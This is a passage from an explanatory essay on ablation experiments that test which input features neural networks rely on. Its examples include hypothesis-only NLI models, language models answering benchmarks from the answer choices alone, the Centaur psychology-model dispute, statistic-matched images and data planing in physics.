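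Across 12 models trained on MNLI, attentiveness ranged from 47% to 82%. On RTE, a smaller entailment dataset, it was at least 97% for every model that had learned the task. Hypothesis-only models beat always guessing the most common label by 26 points on MNLI and 10.5 on RTE, so models were less attentive on the dataset with the stronger shortcut. Results can also depend on the prompt. GPT-3 changed 93% of its MNLI answers when given only instructions, but 62% when the prompt also included three sets of worked examples.

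Some of the unchanged answers may be a reaction to unfamiliar inputs, since the two sentences in an ordinary MNLI pair are about the same subject. The language model T5-large changed 71.5% of its answers before retraining and 99.7% after retraining with randomly paired sentences labelled "neutral". Its accuracy on ordinary examples stayed at 89.3%, so that accuracy evidently did not depend on the behaviour behind the unchanged answers.

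The swap resembles the masking test because it keeps T(x) and replaces everything else. It supports the claims that the premise holds information about the label and that the network responds to it. However, the attentiveness score also counts changes from "entailment" to "contradiction", where the new answer is still wrong. Counting only changes to "neutral" would better measure whether the network uses the premise correctly. Unchanged answers support the claim that the network uses the hypothesis, because nothing else in the swapped pair points to the old label.

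### Answering without the question

An experimenter can run a similar ablation on multiple-choice tests for language models by removing the question and keeping only the list of answer choices as T(x). Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, on the choices alone. The figures below are percentages.

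| Benchmark | Guessing | Trained on choices alone |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25 | 39 |
| MMLU-Pro | 10 | 41 |
| SuperGPQA | 10 | 34 |
| TruthfulQA v2 | 50 | 83 |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 10 | 51 |

MMLU-Pro extends MMLU with wrong answers written by a language model, which seem easier to recognise as wrong. Without the extra training, the same model scored 23% on MMLU-Pro. Chandak and colleagues note that each accuracy is only a lower bound on the best accuracy possible without the question, and that a model may not use these shortcuts when it has the question.

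Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, ran the frozen version of this ablation on 12 language models. Without seeing the question, all of them did better than random guessing, and GPT-5 correctly answered 55.7% of ARC, a set of school science questions. The models' written reasoning suggests that they sometimes guessed the missing question and then answered it. When a model tried this on ARC, its guess matched the real question in 83% of cases where its answer was right, but only 9% where it was wrong.

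Deleting the question therefore doesn't delete all the information in it. A Speck mask destroys the value of C completely, but a model that knows the subject can use the answer choices to reconstruct a deleted question. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in benchmarks, checks for this. It prompts a model to guess the question while answering from the choices, then prompts a model to judge how well the guess matches the original.

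Other successes rely on cruder cues. One ARC question was about demonstrating an exothermic reaction, and the choices were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the car engine, which is correct, because it was the only item not found in a kitchen. When Balepur and colleagues replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model chose the glass bottle. This swap tests the shortcut more directly than the score on choices alone, because it changes the suspected cue and leaves a correct answer available.

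One possible fix is to delete every question that a model can answer from the choices alone. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, tried this on 11,990 four-choice questions from Ukraine's examinations for judges. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 38.3% correctly without seeing the questions. Ovcharov showed it each question's choices in eight random orders and removed the question if Haiku was right at least five times. On the remaining 8,128 questions, Haiku scored 20.4%, but GPT-5.6, which was not used in the filtering, still scored 51.5%. The filter had removed the cues that Haiku could use, so Haiku's low score was not an estimate of the highest score a model could get from the choices alone.

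A model can also beat 25% by favoring one position. Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.2% blind, but it answered A on 92% of the questions, and A was correct more often than the other letters. Ovcharov corrected for this by putting the correct choice in each of the four positions in turn. If a model picks positions with fixed probabilities p_A, p_B, p_C and p_D whatever the choices contain, these are also its accuracies in the four arrangements. They add up to 1, so their average is exactly 25%. Like the 50% in the masking test, this benchmark is exact however the data are distributed. By this measure, GPT-5.6 exceeded chance by 26.5 points and Gemini 3.1 Pro by 24.0. Only two of the other 16 models exceeded it by more than 3.1 points.

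A high score on the choices alone does not establish any of the three claims. Comparing it with the score on the full input is more informative. On ARC and MMLU, models are much more accurate when they also see the question, which supports the claims that the question adds information and that the models use it. On the graduate-level SuperGPQA, some models that answered without reasoning scored about the same with or without the question. Keeping the choices and swapping in a different question would show whether those models ignored the question or used it but gained little accuracy.

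### The dispute over Centaur

Centaur is a 70-billion-parameter Llama language model that Binz and colleagues (2025) trained further to predict people's choices in psychology experiments. Its training data, Psych-101, contain over ten million choices from 160 experiments. Each prompt contains the task instructions, followed by a record of what a participant saw, chose and was told about the outcome. People's choices often depend on their earlier ones, so the choice history is an obvious candidate for T(x).

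Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, found that Centaur could beat specialised cognitive models on some tasks without any description of the task. On other tasks, it did worse than those models when Xie and Zhu removed the choice history.

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, a critique in the journal *National Science Open*, went further by altering the prompts for four tasks in three ways:

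- They removed the instructions but kept the record of stimuli, choices and outcomes.
- They removed everything except the choices themselves.
- They replaced the instructions with an order to answer J every time.

Liu and Ding measured how much probability Centaur gave to the participants' real choices. With false instructions or none, it beat the specialised models on all four tasks and the original Llama on two. With only the choices, it still beat the specialised models on two tasks. They conclude that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues and doesn't truly understand instructions.

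Their results don't show that Centaur uses only those cues. On every task, it predicted significantly better with the original prompt than with any altered one, even where it still beat a specialised model with the altered prompt. The record of stimuli and outcomes may also reveal much of what the missing instructions said. The order to answer J tests whether Centaur follows instructions, but it was trained to predict what people chose. Liu and Ding acknowledge that part of the drop may come from the altered prompts' unfamiliar format.

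In Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute said that four tasks were too few to refute the wider programme but enough to shift the burden of proof. Centaur's creators had not answered questions about the critique when the article appeared.

A broader test came from other researchers. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, trained smaller models on Psych-101 and altered the prompts for 27 experiments. They measured the information retained as

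R = (ln k − L_altered) / (ln k − L_original),

where L is the average log-loss in nats and ln k is the loss from guessing equally among k options. R is 1 if the alteration costs nothing and 0 if the model does no better than guessing. The results are averages over eight models.

| Prompt | Information retained |
|---|---|
| Complete | 1.00 |
| No instructions | 0.84 |
| Placeholders for what participants saw and were told | −0.12 |
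| Choice history only | −0.26 |

The last two prompts also included a minimal statement of the available options. The placeholders keep the layout of each trial but replace, for example, a number of points with "some points". Most of the loss occurs when the placeholders are introduced, so these models use the content of the stimuli and outcomes.

Oh and Gobet also conclude that choice history alone is not sufficient, but this experiment can't establish that. A negative R means the models did worse than a predictor with no information. Missing information can't cause that, because a model without information could still guess. The models were making confident errors on prompts they had never learned to handle, much as Gohr's frozen network lost accuracy that a table lookup would have kept. A model retrained on choice histories alone would give a fairer estimate of what those histories contain.

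Together, these experiments support the claim that models of this kind use more than the choice history. Xie and Zhu's removal of that history supports the claim that Centaur also uses it. The rest of the prompt very plausibly holds more information about the next choice, since people respond to what they see, but the drop measured on a frozen model does not by itself measure how much.

### Images that match only chosen statistics

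Researchers can generate artificial images that share a chosen statistic with real images and are otherwise as random as possible. The simplest statistics are the average value of each pixel in a class and the covariances, which measure how each pair of pixels varies together. Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022) found in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* that networks use such simple statistics first and more complex ones only later in training.

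Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, trained networks on real images and tested them on artificial ones throughout training. To make an artificial cat image, for example, they drew pixel values from a normal distribution with the means and covariances of real cat pictures. The normal distribution has the highest entropy of any distribution with those means and covariances, so it adds as little other structure as possible. The artificial images based on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, look nothing like their categories to a person, even in a version that kept pixel values within the valid range.

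Early in training, the networks classified many of these images correctly. Later they lost much of this ability, and their accuracy often fell below chance. Accuracy declined little on simple datasets such as MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, where means and covariances are enough to draw a recognisable digit.

Belrose and colleagues also edited real images to give one class the means and covariances of another. If P is the original class and Q the target, the edit is

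x′ = A(x − μ_P) + μ_Q,

where μ_P and μ_Q are the class means and the matrix A converts one set of covariances into the other while moving the pixels as little as possible. After about 1,000 of 65,536 training steps, networks of one design, ConvNeXt, assigned over 40% of the edited images to the target class. Random answers would do so 10% of the time, and a network that recognised the original objects would do so less often.

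Generating the artificial images is similar to masking, since both keep the feature and randomise everything else. But each Speck pair has its own XOR difference, while the covariances describe a whole class of images. The experimenter therefore can't replace each image with another that has the same T(x), and the proof that a network limited to T(x) must score 50% no longer applies.

Matching means and covariances also leaves most of a distribution unspecified. Suppose an image has three pixels, each equal to 1 or −1. Their product is always 1 in one class and always −1 in the other, and within each class the permitted combinations are equally common. In both classes, every pixel then averages zero and no two pixels are correlated. Artificial data with matched means and covariances would have the same distribution for both classes, yet a network that multiplies the three pixels would classify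 every real image correctly. This is the XOR task again, with the parity of three pixels as the label.

The opposite mistake is also possible, because a simple rule's accuracy can differ between real and artificial data even if the rule uses no complex pattern. Suppose a rule answers "cat" whenever a picture's brightness exceeds 0.5, and the brightness of cat pictures has a mean and a standard deviation of 1. If the brightness is 0 or 2 equally often, the rule recognises half the cats. If it is normally distributed, the rule recognises 69%. Matching the means and covariances of the pixels guarantees equal averages only for linear and quadratic functions of the pixels, and a network's accuracy is not the average of such a function.

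Belrose and colleagues extended the method to text and proved that these statistics correspond there to the frequencies of short sequences of tokens (words or parts of words). They tested the Pythia language models on random text that reproduces the frequencies of single tokens or of adjacent pairs. The models' predictions improved early in training and then became worse. In the larger models, they improved again as the models learned to pick up the pattern from the input text. A later paper, *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025), cites the result of Refinetti and colleagues to support its thesis and illustrates the order of learning with a perceptron, a very simple network.

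The editing experiment is good evidence that a network uses the feature early in training, because the network's answers follow the statistics when the experimenter changes them. The evidence isn't perfect, because multiplying by A also changes more complex statistics. The later failure on artificial images suggests that the trained networks use more than means and covariances. But the failure could also be partly due to the images being unfamiliar, so it is weaker evidence than a positive masking test. If the networks do use more, and are more accurate as a result, the images must also contain useful information beyond means and covariances.

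### Reweighting particle collisions

Physicists can remove a known feature's information about the label without altering any input. Chang, Cohen and Ostdiek (2017), in *What is the Machine Learning?*, call their method data planing, after the woodworking tool that smooths a surface. The task is to distinguish collisions that produced a particle of interest (signal) from ordinary ones. The experimenter chooses a variable m, counts how often each value occurs in each class, and gives every event the weight

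w = 1 / (C × frequency of its value of m in its own class),

with the same constant C for both classes. All values of m then have equal total weight in signal and background, so m no longer says anything about the label. Finally, the experimenter trains a new network on the weighted events.

In the earlier photograph example, bright pictures made up 64% of the outdoor class and 16% of the indoor class. With C set to 1, each bright outdoor picture gets a weight of 1/0.64 ≈ 1.6 and each bright indoor picture 1/0.16 ≈ 6.3. Each dark outdoor picture gets 1/0.36 ≈ 2.8 and each dark indoor picture 1/0.84 ≈ 1.2. After weighting, half of each class is bright, so a classifier that uses only brightness can't exceed 50% accuracy.

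Chang and colleagues tried this on simulated collisions that produce an electron and a positron. In the signal events, the pair came from a hypothetical heavy particle called a Z′, and in the background events it came from a photon. The network received the energies and momenta of the electron and positron. The chosen variable was the pair's invariant mass, a nonlinear combination of these numbers that clusters around the mass of the Z′ in signal events. Each result below is an AUC, the probability that a random signal event scores higher than a random background event, so 0.5 is chance. A linear network has no hidden layers, and a deep one has three.

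| Z′ with photon-like coupling | Linear network | Deep network |
|---|---|---|
| Energies and momenta | 0.746 | 0.989 |
| Energies, momenta and invariant mass | 0.939 | 0.989 |
| Energies and momenta, planed in invariant mass | 0.506 | 0.494 |

Planing reduced both networks to chance, which agrees with the physics, because this Z′ couples to other particles in the same way as the photon and differs only in its mass. A second type of Z′ couples differently, and a linear network still reached an AUC of 0.627 on it after planing in mass, so the events must hold other information about the label. Most of that information came from a difference between the directions of the electron and positron. Planing in both that variable and mass reduced the AUCs to 0.524 and 0.532. The remaining excess over 0.5 could be real or an effect of binning the values.

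Planing measures how well a network can classify from the rest of the input when m doesn't help, whereas training a network on m alone measures how well m works by itself. Chang and colleagues prefer planing because the network keeps the same inputs and design, and because a fall to chance is easier to interpret than a small gap between two nearly perfect scores. A gap can come from a network's design rather than from an extra feature. Their linear network scored 0.939 even with the invariant mass as an input, well below the deep network's 0.989, because a linear network can only favour high masses or low ones, while the signal is a peak in the middle.

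Planing has an advantage over both the ceiling and the mask because it needs only the frequencies of m in each class, not the best possible accuracy of m or any artificial events. But it works poorly when those frequencies differ greatly. No weight can balance a value of m that occurs in only one class, and rare values get weights so large that a few events dominate. For example, in a sample of 1,000 events with weight 1 and one event with weight 1,000, the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², is only about four. *JUNIPR* (2018), which reweights one set of simulated particle jets to resemble another, describes this problem and discards about 0.1% of the jets because their weights would exceed 100.

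Serrano (2024), in *Experiment Design for Hypotheses About How NLP Models Work*, applied a similar idea to language by reweighting training data so that individual words no longer predicted the label, then training models on the result. The reweighting largely succeeded, but the models still showed much of the original bias. Serrano's explanation is that balancing single words worsened the imbalance in more complex features. The models had also been pretrained on other text and may have learned some associations from it. Planing is therefore easier to interpret with networks trained from scratch, as in the physics example.

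A score above chance after planing is evidence that the input contains useful information beyond m, but not that the original network uses it. To test whether the network does, an experimenter could freeze it, apply the planing weights only to the test events, and compare its scores for signal and background events with the same m. These events are all real, so unfamiliar inputs would not be a concern. When the score falls to chance after planing, as with the photon-like Z′, the result supports the claim that the original network uses the mass. If the label depends on the input only through the mass, a network can't reach 0.989 without using the mass or something that closely tracks it.
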